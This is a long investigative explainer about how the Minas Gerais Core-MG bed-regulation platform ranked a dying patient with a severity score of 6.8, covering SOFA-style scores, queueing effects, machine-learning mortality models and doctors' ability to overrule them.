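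The state's two June articles on the platform no longer mentioned artificial intelligence. They referred instead to modern technologies, protocols, automated cross-checking and priority indicators. Officials may have dropped an AI feature that was not ready, or they may only have stopped using the term. The 2 June article came out before Molina's death, so its wording cannot have been a response to her case.

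Foreign reporters returned the focus to AI. RT en Español, crediting G1, reported that Core-MG uses technology and AI to classify patients and set transfer priorities. That may be correct, but it may be based on Baccheretti's statements before the launch, so it is weak evidence of how the software worked in June.

The technical requirements suggest a rule-based score rather than a machine-learning model. FUNPEC asked for one module to manage clinical protocols and automate regulation, and another to handle triage and prioritisation in emergencies. It mentioned AI only once, in an item on analysing data to support scientific publications. If a machine-learning model had been meant to rank emergency patients from the start, the requirements for the emergency module would probably have included it. But the requirements cover only the hired company's work, and LAIS could have built a model itself.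 Its October 2025 notice listed research on new computational models and algorithms among the recruits' tasks.

The laboratory has experience with both methods. Nícolas Veras, who chaired the April 2026 selection panel, wrote his thesis on a unified priority score for hospital beds. *Os impactos do Escore Unificado de Priorização (EUP) na regulação do acesso* (Veras, 2024) examines the score's effects in Rio Grande do Norte during the pandemic. Barreto's thesis applied machine learning to the same state's beds. Minas Gerais could have adopted either method or a mixture.

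The state says that Core-MG did not fundamentally change the clinical criteria, which also fits written rules better than a machine-learning model. It had approved guidelines for regulating urgent care in September 2022, in SES-MG's *Deliberação CIB-SUS/MG Nº 3.941* (2022), and programmers could have turned existing criteria into points without much altering their substance. A machine-learning model would have weighed patients in a new way, even if doctors still had the final decision. It would also have needed testing on patients whose records were not used to build it, and there was little time for that between October and May. Bella Gonçalves, the state deputy who requested the July hearing, complained that the department had not presented tests showing that the system was safe.

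The score was probably rule-based, and any AI in the May version more likely helped with the bed search. The documents are incomplete, so this is an inference. Baccheretti's March statement is the best reason to doubt it, because he ran the department and was speaking only two months before the launch.

The state's accounts of Core-MG do not include a formula, a table of points or a list of the variables behind the priority indicators. The state has also not said which functions use AI, or whether a regulating doctor can change the number itself. The department says it provides staff with manuals, but these are hard to find and may be available only to registered users. FUNPEC's requirements refer to a formal agreement and a work plan, which should show what LAIS promised to deliver and by when.

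The platform's history of Molina's request may be the most useful record for her family. FUNPEC wanted the software to have audit trails and data that nobody could secretly alter. If the version launched in May had those features, it should have kept the 6.8, the information that produced it and the name of anyone who tried to change it.

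## How a severity score orders a waiting list

The state has not published Core-MG's formula, so the easiest way to judge the 6.8 is to compare it with scores whose formulas are public. Most of those are rule-based. Experts choose a few measurements that change when a patient is in danger, divide each into bands and assign points to each band. A patient's score is the sum of the points for the bands their measurements fall into.

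NEWS2, an early-warning score from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, helps hospital staff notice that a patient is getting worse. It runs from 0 to 20. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, the score uses breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, and whether the patient is alert or newly confused. A nurse can check all of these at the bedside, so even a hospital whose laboratory closes at night can recalculate the score in minutes.

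SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, measures how badly six organ systems are working: the lungs, blood clotting, circulation, liver, kidneys and brain. Each gets 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. The assessment needs blood tests, so it is slower, but it picks up organ damage that a nurse cannot see. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) points out that SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict who would die, although high scores have since been associated with high mortality.

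### One patient on two days

The patient in this table is invented. She has worsening sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The points follow the original SOFA thresholds, which *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure* lists. The last column shows the same patient on the second day, in a hospital that has not started one of the drugs she needs and has not updated all her results.

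| Organ system | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 2, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (blood oxygen relative to oxygen breathed in) | 320: 1 point | 180, no ventilator: 2 points | 180, no ventilator: 2 points |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per mm³) | 140: 1 point | 90: 2 points | Yesterday's 140: 1 point |
| Circulation (average blood pressure, mmHg) | 68: 1 point | Needs a medium dose of a drug to maintain it: 3 points | 58, drug not started: 1 point |
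| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dl) | 2.5: 2 points | 3.2: 2 points | Yesterday's 2.5: 2 points |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dl) | 1.4: 1 point | 2.4: 2 points | Yesterday's 1.4: 1 point |
| Brain (coma scale, where 15 is normal) | 15: 0 points | 13: 1 point | Not recorded, assumed normal: 0 points |
| **Total** | **6** | **12** | **7** |

With complete data, her score doubles overnight, rising by six points, but the gaps in the data make her seem only slightly worse. Deveci, Boran and colleagues (2026), in *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*, studied 222 sepsis patients in a Turkish intensive-care unit and found that each extra point raised the odds of dying in the unit by about 42%. If that rate held across all six points, her odds of dying would have risen more than eightfold.

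Some points are missing from a patient's score because test results are old or absent. According to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis*, the 2025 revision, SOFA-2, lets users assume that a missing coma-scale value is normal. That is reasonable in a research database but risky on a waiting list, where a busy nurse's omission can lower the patient's priority.

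Patients also lose points when they lack treatment. Under the original SOFA, low blood pressure adds only one point until doctors start drugs to raise it, and the lung score cannot exceed two without a ventilator, however little oxygen is reaching the blood. A patient whose hospital cannot provide these treatments therefore scores lower than an equally ill patient who receives them, even though the untreated patient has the stronger case for a transfer. SOFA-2 partly corrects this. Lobo and colleagues explain that it allows higher lung scores for patients who go without advanced breathing support because none is available. If Core-MG's protocols borrow from the original version, they could underrate how ill patients are in small hospitals like the one where Molina was waiting.

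### Being very ill and being likely to benefit

SOFA and NEWS2 measure how ill someone is. A doctor with one free bed also wants to know who would benefit most from it. That may not be the sickest patient, because someone can be so ill that intensive care will not save them.

The Federal Council of Medicine's five priority classes take both into account. In this table, "limits on treatment" means decisions such as not using a ventilator.

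| Class | Patient | Where the patient should preferably go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life support, is likely to recover, has no limits on treatment | Intensive care |
| 2 | Needs close monitoring because of a high risk of needing urgent intervention, has no limits on treatment | Intermediate care |
| 3 | Needs life support, but is unlikely to recover or has limits on treatment | Intensive care |
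| 4 | Needs close monitoring, has limits on treatment | Intermediate care |
| 5 | Is dying, with no chance of recovery | Palliative care |

Intermediate care offers more monitoring than an ordinary ward and less support than an intensive-care unit. In the reasons attached to the resolution, CFM complained that Brazilian intensive-care units very often admitted patients too ill to benefit, while stable patients who only needed monitoring could have gone to intermediate care. The Brazilian Medical Association's triage recommendations, AMB (2021), describe the resolution as a response to a chronic shortage of beds.

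During the Covid-19 pandemic, some states went further and ranked patients mainly by their prospects. The medical council of Pernambuco, in the north-east, developed a "unified score" for this. Bezerra and colleagues describe its development in *Prioritization to ensure care in COVID-19 pandemic*. Four specialists drafted a flowchart that sent frail patients and those with severe chronic illness straight to palliative care. Other doctors objected that this was all or nothing, and that the remaining patients would get beds in order of arrival. After reviewing the literature further, the group chose to maximise the number of lives saved and the years of life gained. It rejected both "first come, first served" and "sickest first" as wasteful and unfair in a disaster.

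The score combines organ failure with chronic illness and frailty, and patients with the lowest scores get beds first. An early version also gave points for age. Some members of the medical council objected, so the group replaced age with a measure of how well the patient managed everyday life, and kept age only to break ties.

Rio Grande do Norte adopted a version of the severity score in June 2020, and its bed-regulation platform, RegulaRN, calculated it automatically. As Veras describes it, a patient gets one to four points for organ failure, based on a simplified SOFA, and one to four for chronic illness or frailty, for a total of two to eight. Veras found that intensive-care stays became shorter after the score was introduced, but he compared successive months of 2020, when doctors were also learning how to treat Covid.

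Three invented patients show how much the choice of rule matters. Ana is the sepsis patient from the first table, on her second day, and is otherwise healthy. Bento is elderly and depends completely on others for his care. Both need life support. Clara is healthy apart from a new infection and needs close monitoring. For simplicity, the unified scores use the ordinary SOFA total.

| Patient | SOFA | Unified score | Council's class |
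|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Bento | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Clara | 5 | 2 | 2 |

If the sickest patient goes first, the order is Bento, Ana, Clara. The unified score reverses that order to Clara, Ana, Bento. The council's classes put Ana first, then Clara, then Bento. None of these orders comes from a software error or a wrong measurement.

Getting worse can also move a patient up or down the list, depending on the rule. Between the first day and the second, Ana's rising SOFA moves her up a list that ranks by severity, but her unified score goes from 3 to 4, which moves her down a list that ranks by that score.

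If Molina had no serious chronic illness and no limits on her treatment, she probably belonged in the council's first class once she needed organ support. Before that, she may have been in the second class, whose patients should preferably go to intermediate care. The time at which she moved from the second class to the first would matter more to her case than any decimal in her severity score.

### What strict ranking does to waiting times

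Once each patient has a severity score, the simplest rule is to give each free bed to the highest-ranked patient who can use it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for the result.

Suppose there are two groups, with beds going in order of arrival within each, and nobody loses a bed to a later patient. Let W be the average time a new patient would wait for a bed if nobody else were waiting. Let *a* be the share of bed capacity that the higher group uses, and *b* the share that both groups use together. Then:

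Average wait of the higher group = W ÷ (1 − *a*)

Average wait of the lower group = W ÷ [(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)]

If the higher group takes 60% of capacity and total demand is 90% of capacity, the higher group waits W ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times W. The lower group waits ten times as long as the higher group, W ÷ (0.4 × 0.1), or 25 times W. If W is two hours, the waits are 5 hours and 50 hours. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from Minas Gerais.

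The ratio between the two waits is 1 ÷ (1 − *b*), so it depends only on total demand. When demand is at 80% of capacity, the lower group waits five times as long as the higher group, and at 95%, twenty times as long. A ranking rule can therefore put the lower group at a much greater disadvantage as hospitals fill up, even if nobody has changed the software.

Ranking does not lengthen the average wait. If beds went strictly in order of arrival, both groups in this example would wait 20 hours on average. Ranking shortens the higher group's average wait by 15 hours and lengthens that of the lower group, which is half the size, by 30. This is worthwhile if people in the higher group would die sooner without a bed, but it harms anyone wrongly placed in the lower group.

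A scale with one decimal place can create a hundred groups instead of two. Under strict ranking, the size of the gap between scores makes no difference, so a patient at 6.9 goes ahead of one at 6.8 just as a patient at 10 would. A patient's wait depends on how much capacity higher-ranked patients use. With very fine groups, the wait becomes W ÷ (1 − *s*)², where *s* is the share of capacity used by everyone ranked higher. Suppose patients at 7 or above use 60% of capacity, and those between 6.8 and 7 use another 10%. A patient just under 7 waits about 12.5 hours on average, and one just under 6.8 waits about 22. The wait nearly doubles over a fifth of a point because many patients have scores in that range.

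Furtado's complaint that a patient at 6.9 would jump ahead of her sister therefore fairly describes strict ranking. But Core-MG may rank less strictly, with the regulating doctors treating everyone in the same broad severity class as equal unless they need a tie-breaker.

The formula also assumes that any bed suits any patient, that patients arrive at random and stay for similar lengths of time, and that nobody dies while waiting. The assumption that matters most here is that patients never change groups. In practice, a patient in the lower group who gets worse should move into the higher one and wait less. Strict ranking is tolerable only if this happens promptly, because a patient whose score isn't updated keeps the long wait meant for people who could safely wait.

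### Giving credit for time waited

One remedy is to let priority grow as people wait. Suppose everyone starts at zero when they join the list, and patients in the higher group gain priority twice as fast as those in the lower one. With the same demand as before, the average waits are:

| Rule | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Strict ranking | 5 hours | 50 hours |
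| Priority grows with waiting | 16 hours | 29 hours |

Compared with strict ranking, time credit greatly shortens the lower group's wait but triples the wait for the sickest patients. The extra 11 hours could be fatal for people in septic shock.

A gentler method is to raise the severity score slightly for each hour a patient waits. If every patient gained 0.1 an hour, a newcomer at 8 could overtake a patient who joined at 6.8 only during that patient's first 12 hours on the list, and a newcomer at 6.9 could do so only during the first hour. After 32 hours, the waiting patient would be ahead of a newcomer at 10, which would be wrong if the waiting patient were stable and the newcomer were dying. A smaller hourly increase would reduce that risk.

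Brazilian regulators have previously given patients credit for waiting. *Classificação de gravidade para síndromes gripais e COVID-19 na admissão dos casos*, a triage form for flu-like illness and Covid, sorted patients partly by waiting time, in bands from under six hours to more than 48.

This March 2021 form also included oxygen support, age and chronic illness. Patients with higher totals were supposed to move faster, and any missing item counted as one point. RegulaRN also took waiting time into account, according to Veras. The laboratory behind RegulaRN probably built Core-MG, so it would have known about the option.

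The state has not said whether waiting raises a patient's priority in Core-MG. If the score of 6.8 included credit for waiting time, it should have risen slightly even if Molina's condition had not changed. The family says the score did not rise, which suggests that it included no such credit or that the credit was a separate indicator.

### What a 6.8 could represent

The state says Core-MG classifies patients by severity, and according to Furtado, patients with higher scores go first. Both descriptions rule out the unified score as published, because it gives priority to patients with low scores and uses only whole numbers.

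The 6.8 is not a SOFA or NEWS2 total converted to a ten-point scale either. A SOFA of 16 out of 24 converts to 6.7 and 17 to 7.1, while a NEWS2 of 13 out of 20 converts to 6.5 and 14 to 7.0. The designers could have used a scale with different steps, given some items more weight than others, or averaged several indicators. The figure could also be a probability, such as a 68% risk of some outcome, or a position relative to other patients.

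The scale may not end at ten. Furtado said her sister "would have been a 10", which could refer to the top of Core-MG's scale or could be an everyday expression for the most serious case possible. If the scale has a different maximum, a score of 6.8 would indicate a different level of severity.

Even on a ten-point scale, 6.8 may not be low. Among the patients in Deveci and colleagues' study who died in intensive care, the median SOFA score was 12, or 5 out of 10, and three-quarters scored no more than about 6.1 on the same conversion. A patient would reach 10 only with the worst possible result for all six organ systems. If Core-MG's scale resembles SOFA, a patient who scores 6.8 is desperately ill, and the score sounds mediocre only because people read it like a school mark. But if the designers meant every patient in shock to get a 10, and Molina was already in shock, the 6.8 was a serious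 mistake.

The decimal place suggests a precision that clinical data rarely have. In Rio Grande do Norte, 159 of the 267 patients with a unified score of 5 died, as did 84 of the 141 who scored 6. Both death rates are 60%, even though the scores differ by a whole point on a seven-step scale.

The choice of formula can matter more than a decimal difference in the score. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reported a median score of 7 on the original SOFA and 6 on the revised version, SOFA-2, for the same patients. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions using records from 15 Japanese hospitals. Among patients matched for identical scores on the original SOFA, 3.4% of those whose SOFA-2 score was at least two points lower died in intensive care, compared with 9.5%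 of those whose SOFA-2 score was at least two points higher.

More data do not remove the problem. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* draws on 3.34 million patient encounters. Ono and colleagues quote an accuracy figure from it which means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA-2 ranks the one who died higher only about 79% of the time. A score that misorders roughly one such pair in five cannot justify placing a patient with a 6.9 ahead of one with a 6.8 without a doctor comparing the two.

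### How the score could stay the same while she got worse

New tests like the ones Furtado described can leave a score unchanged in several ways, even if the software receives them all.

The simplest way for a patient to deteriorate without her score rising is for a result to get worse within its band. Under SOFA, creatinine can rise from 2.0 to 3.4, a sign that the kidneys are failing fast, without adding a point. Improvements can also cancel out deterioration. Fluids may bring a patient's blood pressure back above the threshold for a few hours while her platelets fall, leaving the total unchanged. A doctor at the bedside would see that she needed more and more treatment to stay the same.

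The score may also not measure what is wrong with the patient. The experts who revised SOFA considered adding the gut and the immune system but left both out because the available measures were not good enough. The score would be especially likely to miss botulism, which Molina's doctors reportedly considered. Botulism paralyses patients but usually leaves them conscious, so their result on the coma scale can look normal until they can hardly breathe. If she had it, her doctors could have been right to be alarmed even if every number on the form looked only moderately bad.

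If Core-MG combines severity with the likely benefit of treatment, her score might barely change as her organs failed, because her severity would rise while her chance of recovery fell. The state's references to severity make this less likely, but it has not said what all its priority indicators measure.

Old or incomplete data could also keep the score down. Bruna Valadares, a nurse in the bed-management team at Hospital e Maternidade Therezinha de Jesus, told Agência Minas that the data hospitals enter let the centre see which patient needs priority at that moment. If the data are old, the centre can't tell from them whether a patient has since become sicker.

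The public record does not show which of these explanations is correct. A 6.8 would have looked the same to her family whether it was correct and other patients in the queue were sicker, it was calculated from the previous day's blood tests, or the formula did not account for her illness. The record also does not show whether a regulating doctor had reviewed the score and agreed with it.

The accounts give only one score, 6.8, and don't say when she had it, so it isn't clear whether her score changed. Molina could have been at 6.8 throughout, or she could have started at, say, 4 and risen as she got worse, with the family learning the figure only near the end. In the second case, the software did raise her score as she declined, and the complaint would be that it raised it too little or too late.

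## Machine-learning predictions and the doctor's power to overrule them

Core-MG's score was probably rule-based, but the laboratory that Minas Gerais chose as its partner has also used machine learning to predict what happens to patients who need a bed. That earlier research used RegulaRN's records from another state, Rio Grande do Norte, and no public document shows that any of its models runs in Core-MG. The research does show what the laboratory could offer if Minas Gerais wanted such a model, and the two projects have people in common. Nícolas Veras, who chaired the panel in the April 2026 recruitment notice from LAIS/UFRN, co-wrote both of the laboratory's papers on these predictions.

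### What the models predicted

The first paper, *Artificial intelligence applied to analyzes during the pandemic* (Barreto, Veras and colleagues, 2023), dealt with Covid. It started with 25,366 bed requests from April 2020 to August 2022 and excluded about a quarter because the record was incomplete or wrong, or ended in a transfer. Of the 18,865 patients left, 28% died.

The second study, *Artificial intelligence applied to bed regulation in Rio Grande do Norte* (Barreto, Farias and colleagues, 2024), also covered other illnesses. It started with 47,056 bed requests from October 2021 to January 2024 and kept 38,023, of which 17% ended in the patient's death. Barreto reported both studies in his doctoral thesis and added a third, on 1,637 newborns.

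In all three studies, researchers tried to predict whether a patient would leave hospital alive. The 2024 paper compared seven models that used the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the SOFA and unified scores, the types of bed, the receiving hospital and the length of stay. Five used decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, and two were neural networks, which adjust thousands of internal weights until their output fits the records. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 20%.

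The best results do not look good compared with the crudest possible method, predicting that every patient survives, which has an accuracy equal to the survival rate.

| Patients | Share who survived | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | 72% | 84.0% |
| Adults and children, all illnesses | 82.6% | 87.8% |
| Newborns | 90.3% | 87.5% |

For newborns, the most accurate model did worse than the crude method. Barreto blames the small number of deaths, about 160, which gave the models too little data to learn from.

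Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. The next table gives the results for adults and children per 1,000 patients, of whom 174 would die. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate model, but one of the neural networks was the best at identifying the patients who would die.

| Method | Deaths it predicts | Deaths it misses | Survivors it expects to die |
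|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 117 | 57 | 65 |
| Neural network | 144 | 30 | 136 |

The neural network misses about half as many deaths as XGBoost but raises twice as many false alarms, and its overall accuracy is only 83.4%. Which model is better depends on which mistake does more harm, so the choice is partly medical and political.

XGBoost's figure for deaths may be too high. In the paper's results, the share of survivors that each model correctly identified is almost identical to its overall accuracy, which happens when software averages a measure over both outcomes. If the researchers' software did the same with the figure for deaths, that figure partly reflects how well XGBoost identified survivors, which it did more reliably.

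A bigger problem with the inputs is that nobody knows the most important ones when choosing a bed. In six of the seven models, the most important input was the type of bed the patient was in at the end of the stay, and in the seventh it was the length of the stay. The final bed is also a strong clue to the outcome, because recovering patients move from intensive care to an ordinary ward. Of patients whose last bed was on a ward, 93% survived, compared with 52% of those whose last bed was in intensive care.

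Barreto acknowledges this in the thesis. He reran the tests with every length of stay set to zero and the first and last bed types made the same, and he writes that the models behaved similarly. He gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy they lost. The receiving hospital, which was among the most important inputs for most of the models, raises the same difficulty, because a regulating doctor ranking the queue does not yet know which hospital will accept the patient.

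### Why a risk of death is a poor guide to priority

Even a model without these faults would not estimate how much difference a bed would make, which is what a regulating doctor needs to know. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of dying with a bed and a 65% chance without one, while another has a 20% chance with a bed and a 70% chance without. The first patient looks worse in hospital records, but a bed lowers the second patient's risk by 50 percentage points and the first patient's by only five.

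RegulaRN's records could help a model estimate the 60% and the 20%, but they are little help with the 65% and the 70%, because the outcome field describes what happened to patients in a hospital bed. People who died in the queue appear to be missing. If the sickest patients with some illness often die before a bed comes free, those who reach one are hardier, and a model trained on them will underestimate how dangerous the illness is for someone still waiting.

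Past treatment can distort the records in another way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. If doctors had used the model to decide who could safely wait, they would have withheld the care that was keeping those patients alive.

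Among patients in the RegulaRN data with unspecified septicaemia, a diagnosis that overlaps with sepsis, Barreto's thesis reports that 72% of those in intensive care died, compared with about 24% of those on wards. The most likely reason is that doctors had sent the sickest patients to intensive care, so the percentages do not show whether intensive care helped. A model can reproduce the difference perfectly without helping anyone decide who should get the next bed.

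A high predicted risk of death could even count against a patient, as a high unified score does. Barreto gives an example of a serious error when beds are scarce. A regulating doctor gives a bed to a patient whom the model expected to survive, but the patient dies. In Barreto's account, others with better chances grew weaker in the meantime.

A model can also be accurate on average while being wrong about patients like Molina, whose death certificate lists septic shock. In the 2024 study, 542 of the 38,023 patients had a recorded diagnosis of unspecified septicaemia, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Botulism, which her doctors reportedly considered, is so rare that a regional database might not contain any cases.

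These models also weren't designed to follow a patient who is getting worse. They had one record for each stay, with no blood pressure readings or laboratory results. A bad new test result could change the prediction only if someone used it to update one of the two severity scores. 78% of patients were in the lowest of the four SOFA bands.

### Models that hospitals have tested on their wards

Other researchers have built models that follow patients throughout their stay, and at least one has done well in a large trial. For *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use a warning system or carry on as usual, and followed about 60,000 hospital stays over a year. Patients in the units with the system had about a 36% lower risk of dying, and their stays were about 11% shorter.

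The system draws much of its information from the way nurses keep records. A nurse worried about a patient tends to check vital signs more often and write more notes, sometimes before the measurements look alarming. The software detects this pattern and shows the risk to the team caring for the patient. This result supports part of the Molina family's complaint, since it suggests that the concern of people at the bedside contains information that measurements alone can miss. A bed-request form that collects only measurements leaves that information out.

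The trial is weaker evidence for what would happen in a statewide queue. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% in the units that used the system. These transfers are probably one way the system saved lives, but they require a nearby bed. In a town without an intensive-care unit, an earlier warning helps a patient only if it gets her into the queue sooner or moves her higher in it.

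Models can also perform much worse at a new hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Among 27,697 patients at one university hospital, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. It performed well below what its developer had reported.

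Barreto warns that his results come from one state and may need adapting elsewhere. Rio Grande do Norte has about 3.5 million people and Minas Gerais about 21 million, and the two states have different hospitals and referral habits. Before using a RegulaRN model, Minas Gerais would need to test it on its own patients, including those who died waiting, and publish the results for sepsis separately from the overall average.

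### Whether clinicians notice when the advice is wrong

The usual safeguard against a bad prediction is that a doctor can ignore it. Barreto writes that the doctor's assessment is sovereign, however accurate the model. The state's health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, had expressed the same view to Agência Minas before the launch.

Experiments suggest that a model can mislead doctors even when they have the power to overrule it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably good model raised this by about three percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it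 by about 11.

The researchers also showed some clinicians an image marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model's images often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have alerted clinicians to the problem. But the images made little difference, and clinicians' accuracy was still about nine percentage points lower than without the model. So even if Core-MG displayed the reasons for its scores, doctors might still miss its mistakes.

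In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made their diagnoses worse whichever source they were told. If the same is true of bed regulation, regulating doctors may have been misled just as easily under SUSfácil, when staff at the requesting hospital assigned the first severity level.

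These experiments used written cases or single images, so wrong answers harmed no patients. Regulating doctors might be more careful with real patients, but they also have more cases to get through and cannot examine the patients they compare. Barreto and colleagues recommend their models partly for periods when requests overload the regulating doctors, and partly to reduce "medical subjectivity". A quick ranking helps doctors most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least time to check it for mistakes. Reducing subjectivity may also mean losing a doctor's justified suspicion that a patient is sicker than her recorded data suggest.

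### Which doctors lost their autonomy

Sâmela Furtado complained that doctors "lost the autonomy" to say who is gravely ill. The state health department answered that regulating doctors reassess each request. Both can be true, because Furtado was talking about the doctors who treat patients and the department about the doctors who manage the queue. The department therefore did not rebut her complaint about bedside doctors, but her complaint is not evidence that software made the final decision.

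The change she describes could still weaken the regulating doctors' review. Under SUSfácil, a regulating doctor could compare the severity level the requesting hospital had chosen with the clinical details on the form, and a mismatch was a reason to ask questions. If Core-MG works out the first classification from the form, the regulating doctor is comparing the software's result with the same details that produced it. The two will usually agree, even when the form is out of date or leaves out what is worrying the bedside doctor.

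Minas Gerais could easily restore the missing opinion by asking the bedside doctor for a separate severity rating and showing both ratings to the regulating doctor. Hospitals would have a reason to exaggerate, since each wants its patients moved first. But the centre could limit this by checking whose ratings turn out to be inflated, and even an exaggerated rating would prompt a second look.

There is also some doubt about who was doing the regulation work, because mid-level staff had at times taken part. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* reports that Poliana Lopes admitted this but said it was not the current model.

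How serious this is depends on what those staff did. If Lopes meant the bed searches that operators normally do under a doctor's supervision, the admission matters little, but then it is hard to see why she would distance the department from that work. If mid-level staff decided how urgent a case was, or closed requests without a doctor, they were doing a doctor's job.

The hearing took place about six weeks after Core-MG started, and the report of it does not give the date when the practice ended. The practice may have been confined to the SUSfácil years, but if it lasted into the first weeks of the new system, it could have overlapped with Molina's time in hospital from 2 to 6 June. The department's assurance that doctors reassess every request appeared on 19 June and describes how the system is supposed to work, so it does not settle what happened two weeks earlier. A list of the users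 who opened her request, with their professions, would settle it.

### What would make the review more than a formality

Time is the first constraint. The state would have needed 80% more doctors' hours to keep the average time per request constant after the jump in requests that Agência Minas reported for Core-MG's first month. Without extra hours, that average would have fallen by 44%. The state promised more regulating doctors in October 2025, according to Agência Minas, and again the following March, but gave no number either time.

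How the doctors divide their time matters more than the average time per request. They can quickly approve the many straightforward requests. Cases need longer when the diagnosis is uncertain, the patient's condition is changing fast or the hospital disputes the score. Molina's case probably met at least the first two conditions. A centre could set aside time for such cases even if it could not give every request ten minutes.

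Doctors also need the authority to change the score itself. Suppose a regulating doctor thinks a patient scored at 6.8 should go ahead of one scored at 8, and the software lets the doctor pick her for the next bed but not change her score. If no suitable bed comes free before the shift ends, the next doctor sees her still at 6.8, with no sign of the first doctor's judgement. A corrected score, or at least a visible note beside it, would remain until someone had a reason to change it.

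Some information will never fit on the form, so the regulating doctor must be able to talk to the bedside doctor. A five-minute call can establish that a patient has needed more oxygen every hour since noon, or that the team no longer believes the diagnosis it entered. A bedside doctor who disagrees with a ranking must also be able to call someone who can act on the objection, because otherwise they can only protest by resubmitting the form.

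Training, which one doctor at the July hearing called insufficient, affects doctors' ability to overrule a score. Doctors who do not know what a score leaves out cannot tell when to distrust it. If the formula ignores breathing effort, for example, they need to know that before they assess a patient with spreading paralysis.

The state also needs a record of what its doctors do with the scores. On 2 June, Agência Minas listed the traceability of requests among the platform's advantages, but did not say whether that includes changes to a patient's priority. A useful log would record both those changes and the reviews in which the doctor left the score alone, so that unchanged scores that doctors had reviewed could be distinguished from those nobody had opened.

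With such a log, the state could calculate how often doctors overrule the first classification. A rate close to zero could mean that the software is very good or that the doctors approve whatever it shows them. To find out which, the state could put invented patients with deliberately wrong scores into training sessions and count how many of those scores the doctors correct. The state has not published an overrule rate or the results of any such test.

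## Whether a higher score would have saved her

If the 6.8 was wrong and a doctor had changed it to a 10, the change would have saved Molina only if it had brought her a bed sooner and treatment there had worked. There may be no hospital able to take even the patient at the top of the list, and a patient who gets a bed within the hour can still die of an infection whose source nobody has found.

### How many beds were within reach

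Molina's district had no intensive-care beds, but on paper the surrounding region was fairly well supplied. According to SES-MG's *Monitoramento PDR Macro Sudeste* (2024), south-eastern Minas Gerais had 276 public adult intensive-care beds for 1.6 million people in April 2024. That is about 1.7 per 10,000 people, compared with a national public average of 1.4. Juiz de Fora had 146 of these beds, and Muriaé, the region's second hospital centre, had 45.

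Nearly all of the region's adult intensive-care beds were probably occupied at any given moment, but beds still come free as patients recover or die. If 97% were occupied and the average stay was ten days, about 27 would open each day, or more than 100 during the four days Molina spent in São João Nepomuceno. At the state's average rate for 2023, the region would have made about 17 requests for intensive care a day. Some beds go to patients already in the same hospital, for instance after emergency surgery, so fewer were available for these requests than the rough figures suggest. Even so, at least one adult intensive-care bed very likely opened in the region while she waited.

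June is a bad time to need an intensive-care bed, because respiratory viruses spread every year around then. In June 2025, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas abre novos leitos para reforçar a rede de atendimento* reported that the state had opened 58 extra beds, mostly for intensive care, but all in four hospitals in Belo Horizonte. For 2026, SES-MG's *Nota Técnica nº 1/SES/SUBRAS-SPAH/2026* (2026) set out how hospitals could open new beds for severe respiratory illness or convert existing ones. Converting beds doesn't increase the total and can leave fewer for patients with other illnesses.

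Demand was also rising faster than admissions. On the day Molina entered hospital, Agência Minas reported that daily requests had grown by 17.6% in Core-MG's first days, to 3,013, while the admissions Core-MG arranged had grown by 6.1%, to 2,047. These figures cover every kind of bed across the state, and some of the extra requests may have been duplicates. They don't show how full the south-east's intensive-care units were from 2 to 6 June, which matters most here.

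The region had hoped for more beds. State prosecutors and the city of Juiz de Fora sued the state over the halted construction of a regional hospital there, and TJMG's *Termo de Cooperação Técnica nº 005/2025* (2025) brought in a specialist court committee to help the judge resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the state resumed work on five other abandoned hospitals. Soares (2026) reported in *MG: saiba onde ficam e quantos leitos terão os novos hospitais regionais* that three had begun to open in stages by July 2026. One is in Divinópolis, in the same part of the state as Oliveira. Its new beds may have eased the pressure on Oliveira's hospital, but Juiz de Fora got no such relief.

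### Why the bed was 300 kilometres away

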